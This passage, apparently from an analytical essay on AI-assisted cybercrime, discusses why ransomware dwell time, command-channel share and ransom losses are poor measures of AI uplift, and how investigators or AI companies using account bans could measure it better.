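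Companies that investigate break-ins publish better data on how attacks unfold. They often report dwell time, which for ransomware is the time between the break-in and the encryption of files. Faster attackers should shorten it, but it was already falling before attackers had agents. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Secureworks showing that the average fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks attributes this mainly to criminals' fear of detection, which led them to choose simpler and quicker attacks. A still lower figure in 2026 would be expected even without AI if that trend had continued. For attacks that defenders interrupt, dwell time also falls when the defenders improve.

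The share of incidents in which investigators find a command channel is also a poor measure of the uplift. Most intruders who explore a network have always needed one, so AI can't raise the share by much. The share might even fall if more attackers log in with stolen passwords.

Losses are also hard to attribute to AI, because they vary widely from year to year. Surveys by Sophos found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, just as criminals were starting to use coding agents. Several of the sources that Murray and colleagues consulted report that companies have become less willing to pay, which could lower payments enough to hide a substantial increase caused by AI.

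Investigators could learn more by recording how long each stage of an attack took and whether the attacker used AI, then comparing attacks on similar victims. They would still miss attackers who hid their AI use well. Account bans offer a cleaner comparison, because an AI company that closes an account in the middle of an attack could work with the victim to find out whether the intruder slowed down.
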